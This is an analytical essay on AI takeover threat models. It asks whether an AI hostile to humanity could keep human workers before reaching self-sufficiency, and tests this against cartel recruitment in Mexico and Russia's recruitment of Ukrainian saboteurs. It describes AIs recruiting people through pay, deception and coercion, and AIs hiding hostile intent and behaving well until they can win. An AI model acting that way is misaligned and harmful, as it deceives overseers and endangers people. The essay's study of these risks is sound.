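# Where the comparison between violent criminal employers and an AI hostile to humanity fails

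## Why a hostile AI would need human workers, and what the criminal example is meant to show

People who study the risks of advanced AI often discuss a scenario they call takeover, in which AI systems with goals opposed to those of humanity force people out of power or kill them. Such systems run on chips in data centers. For now, people make the chips, mine the materials for them, keep the power stations running and replace whatever breaks, so an AI that attacked humanity today would be attacking workers it needs.

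Optimists argue that a hostile AI would fail because it would depend on human workers, who would quit once they knew it meant to destroy or displace them. Pessimists point to drug cartels, which kill openly and still find people to drive, guard and shoot for them. If known killers can recruit workers, perhaps a known enemy of humanity could too. Optimists reply that a cartel and a hostile AI are different kinds of employer. They clearly differ in many ways, and most of the dispute is about which differences would affect whether people worked for the AI.

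### When an AI could do without people

A hostile AI would need human workers only until AI systems reach self-sufficiency, when they and their machines could maintain and copy themselves without human labor. The term comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a January 2026 post, Cotra described a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would have to constantly repair the power grid and its buildings just to keep running. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them.

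Ability alone does not meet this definition. An AI that could in principle run a power grid is not self-sufficient if people still do the work and no robots are ready to take over. Cotra links the milestone to human extinction because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. She also expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

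An AI could be self-sufficient and still rely heavily on human workers. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines "adequacy" as the point when machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without people, even though removing the people then would still wreck output. Adequacy in the production of AI itself, from fabs to power plants, is close to bare self-sufficiency. An AI that had only just reached it could survive a walkout but be badly weakened, which might be enough to make it lose if it were in the middle of a conflict. The need for human workers would fade over some years, gradually weakening the optimist's argument.

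Estimates of how long people have before then differ by decades. Cotra's January post said that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In June 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra kept to her ten-year estimate. Lee put the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years below 10%, gave a median of fifty years, and allowed a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes.

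Lee's reasons are mostly about how slowly machines spread through the physical world. Six years before the exchange, he watched a company's wheeled sidewalk delivery robots work well on a university campus. The company has grown a good deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee knows of no major breakthrough they were missing. He estimates that it would take another ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, and the AI is improving fast. She also thinks very capable AI might bypass humanoids by directing laboratory work toward tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves.

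Events since June bear more on her side of the disagreement than on his. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued in November that the AI company Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning AI's contribution had roughly doubled the best earlier sustained pace of progress. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That should bring self-sufficiency forward if intelligence is the bottleneck, but much less so if the bottleneck is hardware, such as robot elbow motors that wear out in a week. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from a similar contrast between software, which is easy to copy, and robots, which somebody has to build. Other forecasters fall between her view and his. In *AI researchers debate what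 we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, yet expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, relays a prediction by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, well before any of these dates. If Christiano is right, and self-sufficiency takes roughly as long as Cotra or Lee expects, an AI could be in open conflict with people whose labor it would still need for years.

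### Paid, deceived and coerced labor

An AI could get people to work for it in more than one way, and the optimist's argument applies more strongly to some than to others.

Paid labor is work done for a wage by someone who knows who the employer is. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, already pay people to run errands through RentAHuman, an online marketplace. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reproduces an advert an agent posted for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a Pepsi. The advert calls the user "My human David", so anyone who took the job would have known that software was hiring them.

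In deceived labor, the worker has a false belief about the employer or the job. Krook's main concern is an agent that plans a crime and divides the work among people, telling each only what they need to know, like the mastermind in a heist film. A courier who carries a parcel for such a plan, thinking it is an ordinary delivery, is a deceived worker. Deceived labor is already hard to distinguish from paid labor. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 job postings from RentAHuman in February 2026 and found that 99 had come in through programming interfaces instead of the ordinary website, all labeled "human". A person may have been behind some of them, but the workers had no reliable way to tell.

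Coerced labor is work done under threat. For example, an engineer might keep a power station running because the AI has threatened the engineer's children.

Knowing that the AI is hostile deters paid workers more than deceived or coerced ones. A deceived worker may know that a hostile AI exists without realizing that this week's job serves it, and a coerced worker is forced to work even when they know it does.

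Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an early statement of the pessimist's view on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists ways AIs might recruit human allies: manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and genuine promises. The AIs would promise that they will probably end up in charge somehow, and "we'll treat you better when we do." Once a recruit sees what is going on, deception fails and manipulation probably becomes harder. Threats and promises could in principle still work, and a cartel also uses both openly.

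Karnofsky's recruits have a fairly small job, though. They rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AIs have somewhere to operate that the authorities cannot easily find or shut down. This may not take many accomplices. Karnofsky also treats exposure as dangerous for the AIs because people could attack the few places where most of the servers are, but that danger is unrelated to labor. His list makes it believable that an AI could find its first helpers, but it is little help with the harder question of whether miners and chip technicians would keep coming to work after the news broke.

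### The argument and the counterexample

Set out in steps, the optimist's argument runs as follows.

1. Until it reaches self-sufficiency, an AI cannot keep itself running, let alone win a conflict, without human labor.
2. People who know that the AI means to harm humanity as a whole will refuse to work for it.
3. So if people learn of its hostility before it reaches self-sufficiency, the AI loses its workers and then loses the conflict.

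Step 2 describes revealed hostility, the situation in which people know that the AI means to harm humanity as a whole. Nobody has observed this situation, so most people who accept step 2 probably rely on a general belief that nobody will work for an organization that kills people like them. Cartels are a counterexample. They are violent criminal employers, which are organizations that manage to recruit even though people know they kill.

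The counterexample removes the easiest reason for believing step 2, but it does not show that step 2 is false. The optimist then has to explain why people would stop working for an AI hostile to all of humanity when they keep working for cartels. The optimist reply is that an AI would lose its human workforce if its hostility were revealed, and that criminal employers do not refute this because they differ from the AI in ways that matter. The reply depends on whether those differences do matter.

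Lee came close to stating step 2 in the *Asterisk* exchange. Cotra had asked him about a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled people keep an AI population going, wearing cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee thought something like this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though it would take tens of millions of people. But "I don't think the humans in that scenario would put up with that," he said, adding, "I hope they wouldn't." Nothing in the scenario makes the AI hostile. Lee thinks people would find direction by earpiece intolerable in itself, though he offers this as an intuition mixed with a good deal of hope. Cotra worried that if the number of necessary people fell to thousands or hundreds, a few "coerced people or willing defectors" might be enough.

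Even if the AI needs human labor, as Step 1 claims, it does not need all of that labor when it first becomes openly hostile. It only needs to be confident of getting the labor later. Cotra herself raises the possibility that AIs might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret, and might firmly control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. An AI in that position would have taken the weapons before securing all the workers it needed. The workers would then be choosing whether to defy a power that had already won, which is very different from quitting a job while governments and police are still on their side.

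The strength of this objection depends on whether an AI could seize that kind of power while people still ran the physical economy. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes Cotra's account of one route, in which rogue AI agents take over running an AI company from within while governments and militaries grow dependent on its systems. Steckler thinks a military overthrow of governments is unlikely. Lee is also doubtful. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he argues that a rogue AI would begin at a massive material disadvantage to governments and large corporations, which would not want to give up their power.

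The objection has a second part, which holds even if the skeptics are right. Whether an AI attacks depends on what it expects people to do. An AI that wrongly expected to find workers might attack and lose, but do terrible harm on the way. The optimist reply, if true, is a reason to think that humanity would win such a conflict, but it prevents the conflict only if the AI believes it too. An AI that did believe it could wait. Cold Takes describes AIs that mostly behave themselves, and grow more numerous and useful, until they see a real chance of winning. Step 2 never applies to an AI that hides its intentions until it is self-sufficient.

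### Which differences count

A difference between an AI and a cartel supports the optimist reply only if it is real and changes what workers or the people around them do by enough to matter. An AI has no face, does not sleep and has never been to prison, but these differences don't obviously help the optimist.

The usual pictures of a cartel and a hostile AI may both be wrong, so they are worth checking against reality. For example, an optimist might argue that cartels differ from a hostile AI because they never threaten their own people. If cartels do threaten them, that difference disappears.

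The condition about behavior rules out more differences than one might expect. One of these is probably the fact that an AI is not human. RentAHuman presents itself as a place where AI agents hire people, and the 303 postings that Mehta and Deshkumar examined had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per posting. This is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI they knew was hostile, because two thirds of the postings came through the ordinary website, the jobs were small, and no employer there had declared itself hostile to anyone. But it does suggest that the strangeness of working for software keeps few people away, so any deterrent would have to come from the hostility.

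Behavior here includes that of people who never work for the AI. What a cartel driver's parents, neighbors and local police do can matter as much as what the driver wants. If a difference between criminal employers and the AI leaves a worker willing but leads the neighbors to report the worker, the AI still loses labor.

The size of an effect matters because an employer can lose many workers and still operate. Suppose a power station has a hundred operators and needs sixty to run. If some difference between the AI and a criminal employer makes thirty of them quit, the station keeps running, but if fifty quit, it stops. So nobody can judge whether an effect is large enough to matter without some idea of how many workers the AI needs and how easily it could replace those who leave.

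A difference that meets all these conditions can also support the pessimist's case. Karnofsky imagines AIs earning money through trading and research until their economy is at least as big as the human one. An employer with that much income could offer higher wages than any cartel has ever been able to pay.

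## How violent criminal organizations get people to work for them

If most cartel members were captives, cartels would be poor evidence that people choose to work for known killers. Mexico is a good place to check this, because researchers have tried to estimate the size of its whole cartel workforce, and investigators have spent two years investigating a ranch where one cartel trained recruits.

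### Estimating the size of the workforce

Mexico's cartels lose people every week to killings and prison, yet violence has not fallen, so they must be finding replacements. Nobody has a list of cartel members, so *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023, *Science*) estimates the number of recruits from these losses.

Its inputs are official figures for homicides, missing persons and imprisonments over about ten years, plus a list of 150 cartels active in 2020. Mexican researchers compiled the list from newspapers and blogs, noting the states where each pair of cartels fought or cooperated. Because many of the dead and imprisoned had nothing to do with cartels, the team assumed that cartel members made up 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of the people sent to prison.

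For each cartel *i*, with *C<sub>i</sub>* members out of a national total of *C*, they wrote an equation for how fast its membership changes:

$$\dot{C}_i = \rho C_i - \eta \frac{C_i}{C} - \theta \sum_{j \neq i} C_i C_j S_{ij} - \omega C_i^2$$

The first term is recruitment, which grows with the cartel's size. The next is imprisonment. The state can lock up only about 110 cartel members a week, and each cartel loses its share. The term with the sum covers deaths in fights with other cartels. It depends on both cartels' sizes and on *S<sub>ij</sub>*, which is larger if the two fight in many states and smaller if cartel *i* has many allies. The last term covers dropouts and internal quarrels, which hurt big groups most.

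The researchers then searched for the starting size and the rates that best reproduced the recorded deaths and imprisonments. The best fit had 115,000 cartel members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022. Varying the assumed shares gave a range of 160,000 to 185,000 members for 2022. By these estimates, cartels recruited 19,300 people in 2021, lost 6,500 to fights with rivals and 5,700 to prison, and grew by about 7,000.

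The study's best-known figure comes from its published abstract, where Prieto-Curiel and colleagues write that cartels must recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. That is 18,200 to 19,240 people a year, almost exactly the number of recruits in the model for 2021, when cartels were growing. Replacing the members who died or were imprisoned that year would have taken only about 235 recruits a week. So the figure is probably better read as an estimate of how many people cartels do recruit than as the minimum they need to survive. In a 2026 interview with Zissis, *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, Prieto-Curiel explained the estimate by saying that with fewer recruits the cartels would already have collapsed, and with more there would be more violence than the records show.

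These numbers are large for a criminal enterprise, but they are a small share of Mexico's workforce. *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (Rojas, 2023) reports that about 60 million people had jobs in Mexico in 2023, so cartels employed about three of every thousand workers. Each year they recruited about one person for every 3,100 workers. Recruits are mostly young men, though, and Prieto-Curiel counts about 17 million males between 15 and 35. If nearly all recruits came from that group, about one in 900 of them would join each year.

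### How far to trust the numbers

These figures all come from a model and depend heavily on the two assumed percentages. In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, the drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) considered both percentages only weakly justified. If the true shares were 20% and 10%, every cartel could be twice as big, with twice the yearly intake, and the equation would work just as well. By the same logic, the published range looks too narrow. The original study produced it by moving the totals for cartel deaths and imprisonments up and down by about a fifth, which should have moved the membership estimate by about a fifth as well, to between 140,000 and 210,000.

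Rojas, a mathematician, similarly argues that researchers can use losses to infer how many people cartels recruit, but not how many they have. A workforce of 100,000 that recruits 1% of its size each year takes in as many people as one of 50,000 that recruits 2%. Rojas also points out that the model needs 22,350 numbers to describe who fights whom, and that the researchers filled these in with a formula of their own. He thinks an educated guess about the share of members who die or go to prison each week would have done as well.

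No one can check the estimate against a real count, either. The researchers admitted this in their published paper, as quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Study identifies crime groups among Mexico’s biggest employers*. In the same article, Victoria Dittmar of the research group InSight Crime questions who counts as a member. The term might cover a politician who takes a bribe or someone who helps a cartel once. Ioan Grillo, a journalist who has covered the cartels for years, distrusted the formulas but suspected the true number might be even higher.

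The model's estimate can be partly checked for the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, which the study ranks as Mexico's largest. The model puts its membership at about 31,000, while the US Drug Enforcement Administration puts it at about 19,000, according to CBS News' *Grim details of infamous Jalisco cartel's operations revealed*. The two estimates may cover different groups of people, but they differ by less than a factor of two.

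There has been no new count since. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (2025), a follow-up model by Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, kept the total of 175,000 members and about 19,000 recruits a year. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis in 2026 that there were "maybe more today". Official figures show homicides falling steeply under President Claudia Sheinbaum, by 40% on one measure, but Prieto-Curiel is wary of them because the numbers of missing people and extortion cases have risen. If the fall is real, the membership estimate would need revising, because it is based on deaths.

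An error of a factor of two matters little for the argument about AI, because on any of these estimates cartels recruit thousands of people a year into very dangerous work. Caulkins and colleagues calculate from the study's figures that a member's chance of dying or disappearing in cartel conflict is about 3.7% a year. That is about one and a half times the risk of death that American servicemen and women faced over the whole of the Second World War.

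### How the Jalisco cartel recruits

A criminal organization's total membership can include both volunteers and people forced to join. CBS News describes three ways the Jalisco cartel recruits. Experts say most members are volunteers, who come for the pay and the life they imagine cartel members lead. The cartel also seeks out former soldiers and police officers, whose training lets them start as instructors or leaders of squads of gunmen. And it forces others to join, often after luring them with fake job advertisements.

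The volunteers and former soldiers presumably know whom they are working for, so they count as paid labor. People who answer a false advertisement are deceived at first, then coerced once they find out where they are. The cartel therefore uses all three kinds of labor. If the experts are right, it relies most on paid labor, even though paid workers are the ones whom knowledge of an employer's violence ought to deter most.

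The experts' judgment has to carry a lot of weight here, because no good count of forced recruits seems to exist. The 2023 study does not separate them from volunteers. The 2025 follow-up does, though only in theory. When a cartel member approaches somebody, the approach is forced with probability *π<sub>f</sub>* and voluntary with probability *π<sub>v</sub>*, and otherwise it fails. The chance that the person joins is

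$$P = \pi_f + \pi_v \frac{e^{\Sigma}}{1 + e^{\Sigma}}$$

Here *Σ* measures how attractive joining looks. It rises with the cartel's pay and falls with the person's legal income, with government benefits, and with how likely the person thinks prison or death is. Legal income and benefits make up most of what economists call the outside option, the best a worker can expect after refusing or leaving. A better outside option means fewer volunteers, but it makes no difference to someone the cartel takes by force. The researchers estimate that cartel recruitment would rise by 26% if Mexico abolished its social programs, though they say the size of such effects is unclear.

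In this model, fear of death reduces volunteering without ending it, because some people mind the risk less than others and some underestimate it. For an AI to lose its workforce, as the optimist expects, learning that it is hostile would have to make *Σ* very low for nearly everyone it could use, including people who care little about danger. The AI would also have to be unable to force many people to work, because knowing more about the employer does not directly reduce *π<sub>f</sub>*.

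### The Izaguirre ranch

The best-documented case of forced recruitment is the Izaguirre ranch, outside Teuchitlán, Jalisco. The National Guard raided it in September 2024, arrested ten armed people, freed two captives and found a body, Noticias NPI reported. The case then stalled. In March 2025 the Guerreros Buscadores de Jalisco, a group that searches for missing people, found hundreds of shoes and pieces of clothing there, along with what appeared to be burnt bone. State prosecutors later published photographs of 1,844 garments and belongings so that families could look for anything they recognized, according to La Voz.

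After police arrested José Gregorio Lastra, the alleged head of a recruiting operation for the CJNG cartel, Mexico's federal security minister, Omar García Harfuch, explained how it had worked. Mexico News Daily's *Alleged CJNG recruiter and 2 police arrested in Izaguirre Ranch* gives the fullest account. Lastra's group advertised false jobs on social media, including security guard jobs at 4,000 to 12,000 pesos (about $200 to $600) a week. The recruiters mentioned crime only in closed groups. They told applicants to come to a bus station and drove them to the Izaguirre Ranch, where the cartel took their phones and dressed them in tactical gear. The recruits exercised and trained with firearms for about a month, with no outside contact. The cartel then gave each a position according to ability and sent them to different parts of the country.

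Accounts differ on what happened to those who resisted. García Harfuch, citing Lastra's testimony, said that the cartel beat and tortured people who refused the training or tried to escape, but that he knew of no killings at the ranch. CBS News reports a survivor's account, which it also attributes to the minister, that the cartel killed such people. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, also described the killing of recruits who resisted or failed to meet the cartel's demands, and considered the charred remains consistent with this. The National Guard found a body at the ranch, so at least one person died there, but the number of dead is still disputed.

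In April 2025, then attorney general Alejandro Gertz Manero said investigators had established that the ranch was a recruitment, training and operations center. He said they had found no evidence of cremation and that he had asked laboratories at Mexico's national university to check the analysis (Reacción Informativa, 2025). In October 2026, a masked man who claimed to belong to the cartel told Italian television that it had killed and burned large numbers of people there. The Rio Times' *Mexico Rejects Rancho Izaguirre Claim of 250* (2026) gives his figure in its headline. Federal prosecutors called the claim false and said their forensic work at the ranch was 92% complete, according to *Rancho Izaguirre* (Jiménez, 2026). A day later, the search group contradicted them and called the ranch a very large crematorium (El Financiero, *Colectivos de buscadores ‘contradicen’ a la FGR*, 2026).

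This disagreement may never be settled, because state authorities handled the evidence so badly. Mexico's National Human Rights Commission (CNDH, 2026) found in March that the state prosecutor's office and forensic institute had failed to process evidence properly or secure the site. Twelve officials face an inquiry over this, but a court has postponed their first hearing four times, according to Notisistema's *Posponen audiencia por caso Rancho Izaguirre*.

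The courts have made more progress with the people at the ranch. In July 2025 a court convicted all ten men arrested in the raid, according to ABC Noticias' *Detienen a Alma N., presunta reclutadora del CJNG* (2026), a report on the arrest of Lastra's partner, another alleged recruiter. A separate federal case is still open. Its defendants include two former police officers from the neighboring town of Tala and five men whom the state court has already sentenced, according to Semanario ZETA's *Juez del Estado de México declina amparo a Jalisco por Rancho Izaguirre* (2026). Federal prosecutors say they have charged 15 people in all. The accused include Teuchitlán's mayor, whom a judge sent to trial in May 2025 on charges of organized crime and involvement in disappearances, according to MVS Noticias' *Alcalde de Teuchitlán es vinculado a proceso* (2025).

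García Harfuch said that Lastra recruited from May 2024 until the beginning of March 2025, so the September raid and ten arrests did not stop him. On March 10, his superior in the cartel told him to end the training, apparently because the story had been in the national news for days.

Forced recruitment may only have moved elsewhere after the ranch became notorious. In August 2026 soldiers arrested six men with assault rifles at a camp near Zapopan, also in Jalisco, while several others escaped. The authorities have not confirmed what the camp was for, but search groups said they had received anonymous reports that the cartel was taking forced recruits to places in that area (Cuarto Poder, *Ubican presunto lugar de reclutamiento del CJNG*). *Desde ropa quemada a manchas de sangre* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in the same month another search group found burnt clothing and bloodstains at a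 site in Tlajomulco, which the group thought might be a training camp or a safe house. These finds do not prove that forced recruitment continued, but together they make it hard to believe that it stopped.

### How far the example reaches

The pessimist is right that knowing an organization is violent does not by itself stop people from joining it. Mexicans have had about twenty years to learn what cartels do, yet thousands still join each year, most apparently by choice.

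Violence may still deter some people from working for the cartels. Lastra's group invented jobs, collected applicants from bus stations and held them for a month, which would be odd if enough volunteers were available for the same work at the same price. Other factors could also explain this, since captives may be cheaper and an honest advertisement would attract the police as well as recruits. But the false advertisements fit the idea that many applicants would have stayed away if they had known who the employer was.

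A threatening employer cannot necessarily recruit as many people as it likes, though. About three in every thousand Mexican workers work for a cartel. An organization that needs so few can recruit people who are unusually poor, reckless or easy to trap, so its success doesn't show how other workers would respond. Mexico's cartels recruit a thousand people in about three weeks. At that rate, they could soon fill the small workforce that worried Cotra, but recruiting the first ten million workers for Lee's earpiece scenario would take more than five hundred years.

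Cartels could recruit faster than that, however. Caulkins and colleagues argue that recruitment is a business decision, so cartels hire as many people as they have a use for and could raise wages if they needed more. They estimate that a 1% rise in the US retail price of illegal drugs could bring in about $8,500 a year for every cartel member. They know of no case in which criminals passed up a very profitable drug market because of a general shortage of workers. The cartels' numbers are therefore only a minimum for how many people a violent employer could recruit if it tried.

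The example also covers only certain kinds of work. A month at the ranch was apparently enough to turn someone who had applied to be a security guard into a gunman, but for instructors and squad leaders the cartel looked for people already trained by the army or police. Criminals have sometimes run short of specialists. Caulkins and colleagues cite a shortage around 2000 of chemists who could make LSD in quantity, after the authorities shut down some major producers. Success at recruiting gunmen is weak evidence that an employer could find and keep the technicians who run a chip factory.

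The ranch also had local help. Prosecutors accuse the local mayor and police officers from the next town of taking part, and Carlos Flores, a researcher quoted by CBS News, says complicit local authorities let the cartel operate with impunity in places it controls. Holding recruits for a month is much easier when the nearest police are on the kidnappers' side. An AI that wanted to force people to work would need either officials willing to ignore the crime or enough power to keep the police out.

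## Being hostile to rivals and being hostile to the workers' own kind

A cartel mostly threatens its rivals, officials who get in its way and people who disobey it, while a hostile AI would threaten all humans, including its own workers. A man can drive for the Jalisco cartel without wishing harm on his family or town, but anyone who knowingly worked for the AI would be helping to kill everybody they knew.

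Cartels also kill some of their own recruits, which weakens the contrast a little. But a cartel has no plan to kill all of its recruits, and it needs living customers.

A worker could refuse to work for an enemy of humanity out of fear or loyalty. Fear is a reason to refuse only if refusing would make the worker safer. Loyalty is an unwillingness to help destroy people like oneself, even for personal gain. The cartel example is little help in judging loyalty, because cartels rarely ask recruits to turn against all of their own people.

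### What "hostile to humanity" can mean

People could call an AI hostile to humanity if it meant to kill everyone or to rule over people while keeping them alive, or if it wanted the land and energy people depend on and did not care what happened to people as a result.

An AI that meant to kill everyone would differ from a cartel in a way that supports the optimist's argument. Its intended victims would include its own workers and their children, so the workers could not tell themselves that the violence was aimed only at other people.

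An AI that wanted to rule would be much more like the cartels, which already control some towns with the help of local officials. Rulers need subjects, and conquerors have usually found people among the conquered to work for them. Someone who expected an AI to rule could work for it in the hope of a comfortable position, or in the belief that doing so would protect their neighbors.

An AI that is indifferent to humans rather than hostile is harder to classify. If it covered the world's farmland with solar panels and data centers, people would die just as they would if it wanted to kill them. But the harm might come slowly, and each job along the way would look like ordinary construction work. Many people already work in industries that they think are damaging the world over the long run. Indifference would probably put workers off only if they expected it to kill them or their children fairly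 soon, and at that point it hardly differs from a plan to kill everyone.

This difference helps the optimist only if people believe that the AI will kill everyone, which is a stronger condition than knowing that it is hostile. An AI that planned extinction would have a strong reason to say that it only wanted to be in charge, and its workers might find that easier to believe than its actual plan.

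### Ukrainians who work for Russia

Since early 2024, Russian intelligence services have been recruiting Ukrainians over the internet to burn, bomb and spy inside Ukraine. This is the closest real case to people working for an employer hostile to the whole species, because many people believe the employer wants to destroy the workers' own nation.

In a January 2026 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 69% of Ukrainians said Russia was aiming at either physical genocide or the destruction of the Ukrainian nation and statehood, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Almost 70% of Ukrainians say Russia's goal is to destroy Ukrainian nation* (2026). In the institute's early 2025 poll, 28% chose physical genocide and 38% chose the destruction of the nation and its state, according to Espreso's *Two-thirds of Ukrainians say Russia's goal is genocide, Ukraine's destruction* (2025). Ukraine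 is therefore a better test of loyalty to a threatened nation than of how people respond to a plan to kill them all. Jews who worked in Nazi ghettos and death camps did face such a plan, but they were forced to work.

InternetUA's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових. Як ФСБ вербує підлітків* (2026) reprints a late November 2026 report by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which had requested figures from the Security Service of Ukraine. According to those figures, Russian services drew 365 minors into sabotage and terrorism between 2024 and 2026. Minors made up almost 26.4% of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380.

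These are the security service's own counts, and far fewer cases have reached a court. Prosecutors told the broadcaster that since the full-scale invasion began they had charged 45 minors whom Russia had recruited, and that courts had convicted 23. Some of the 365 were presumably too young to prosecute, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The true number could also be higher than 365, because the total leaves out anyone the authorities have not found.

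It at least fits earlier counts. By June 2025 the SSU had arrested more than 700 people, a quarter of them minors, according to a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *Russia grooms Ukrainian teens as spies, saboteurs and unwitting suicide bombers* (2025). The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025) put the figure at over 800 by December. If all these counts cover the same kinds of case, the SSU found somewhere over 500 more recruits in the following year, so recruitment had not slowed.

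#### Why they do it

About 80% of the minors carried out their tasks for money, according to an analysis by a Ukrainian charity and the prosecutor general's office, cited by InternetUA. Handlers typically promise between $100 and $1,000 but don't always pay. One 17-year-old in Odesa burned a car for a promised payment of about $200 and never received it.

Handlers may also blackmail or threaten recruits. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) describes how the work escalates. The first job may be to photograph a place or move a package. Later jobs involve arson, bombs or killing, and by then the handler can use the earlier jobs to threaten the recruit. A recruit never has to decide at any one moment to help destroy Ukraine.

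The SSU's spokesperson, Artem Dekhtiarenko, told the Financial Times that some Ukrainians sympathized with Russia's military actions a decade ago. Hardly any now support the "Russian world", he said, so Russia's agencies switched to offering money. If that is right, it partly supports the optimist. Russia's hostility seems to have driven away nearly everyone who would have helped out of conviction, leaving it with people who needed cash or whom it could trick or frighten.

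#### Whether they know whom they work for

The case tests loyalty only to the extent that recruits knew who they were working for, and accounts conflict on whether they did. Dekhtiarenko said that most recruits acted wittingly, though that might mean only that they knew they were committing a crime. Yuliia Khymeryk, an investigative journalist in Odesa, told The Irish Times that most don't realize they are talking to Russian intelligence officers, and many of those arrested say the same. Defendants facing a possible life sentence for treason have good reason to plead ignorance, while a security service bringing treason cases would prefer that they knew.

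Some workers were deceived. Serhiy Shalaiev, a Ukrainian soldier, pleaded guilty to shooting dead a nationalist campaigner in Odesa in March 2025. Prosecutors believe that the man who directed him claimed to be from Ukraine's security service and promised him a job there. The service warned in June 2025 that Russian operatives were posing as its officers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia impersonating Ukraine's security service to recruit saboteurs, SBU warns*. A recruit who believes them may think he is serving Ukraine.

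Still, by mid-2025 the authorities were warning people about Russian recruiters through mass text messages, highway billboards and screens on passenger trains. An adult who took money from a stranger on the messaging app Telegram to set fire to an army truck must have had some idea who was paying. A good share of the recruits probably either knew or deliberately avoided asking.

Vlad, as the BBC calls him in a report that the Saudi Gazette republished, was 17 when he took part in a plot, foiled by the SSU, to blow up a vehicle once somebody got into it. He said he had considered that he could be helping to kill someone, but "nobody likes conscription officers". He seems to have thought of his intended victims as members of an unpopular profession, and hardly at all as fellow Ukrainians. An AI's recruiters could exploit the same way of thinking by finding people who disliked a particular government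 or company, without needing people who hated humanity. For routine work such as keeping a power station running, they would not have to name a victim.

#### When handlers kill their own recruits

Russian handlers have also killed people who were working for them. On February 1, 2025, a bomb at an enlistment office in Rivne killed the 21-year-old who had brought it. The SSU said that his handlers had set it off remotely to remove an "unnecessary" witness, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian intelligence behind deadly Rivne draft office bombing, Ukraine's SBU claims*. The SSU said that in the same month, handlers tracked a 15-year-old boy by his phone's GPS as he took a bag by taxi to a National Guard unit in the Kharkiv region, then blew it up as he handed it to a soldier, killing both. *Explosions in Ivano-Frankivsk* (Protz, 2025) reports that in March, handlers detonated explosives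 that two boys, aged 15 and 17, were carrying, killing one of them.

A recruit in Kamianets-Podilskyi was told to collect a bomb from a hiding place and take it to a recruitment center. He feared that his handlers would kill him as a witness, so he secretly sent the bomb by courier as an ordinary parcel. The explosion killed the courier and injured seven other people, according to the SSU. This is only one case, as described by the agency that arrested the man. But he apparently knew that his employer was a danger to him personally, and he changed how he did the job rather than refusing to do it.

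The deaths did not end recruitment either. Police recorded nine terrorist attacks by Ukrainian recruits in 2024 and 61 in 2025, including 27 that they stopped in preparation, according to Euromaidan Press. Partway through 2026, the authorities had registered another 31 attacks and prevented 14 more. On December 4, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uncovers 42 Russian Agents Plotting to Assassinate Military Personnel* (2026) reported another group of arrests.

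#### How few they are

Roughly 30 million people live in the part of Ukraine that Kyiv controls. If 1,380 of them worked for Russia over nearly three years, that is about one person in 22,000. Relative to population, Mexico's cartels recruit around nine times as many people a year, and their recruits tend to stay, whereas most of the Ukrainians seem to have done one or two short jobs. For example, the SSU announced the arrests of five suspects across several regions who had between them burned a railway relay cabinet and some military vehicles and left a bomb under a soldier's car.

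Some of the evidence fits the idea that loyalty keeps these numbers small. By April 2025 people had sent the SSU's chatbot more than 5,000 reports of attempted recruitment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). That is about seven reports for every arrest the SSU had made by June, and it leaves out everyone who blocked the recruiter without reporting it. The figures for children support the idea less. By December 2026, 285 children had gone to the police with their parents to report an approach, according to InternetUA's *Росія вербує українських підлітків для диверсій* (2026), which is fewer than the 365 whom Russia recruited.

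But there are other explanations for the small total. Ukrainian courts hand out very long sentences, and the police solve most of these cases, while a cartel recruit in a town with a complicit mayor runs much less risk of arrest. Russia also may not have wanted many more people. *Behind the lines* (2025), a study by ACLED, which collects data on political violence, counts about 400 sabotage incidents in unoccupied parts of Ukraine and attributes about two-thirds of them to local recruits. It finds that sabotage has little effect on the war, and suggests that Russia's effort is modest most likely because it can already hit almost any target it wants with missiles and drones.

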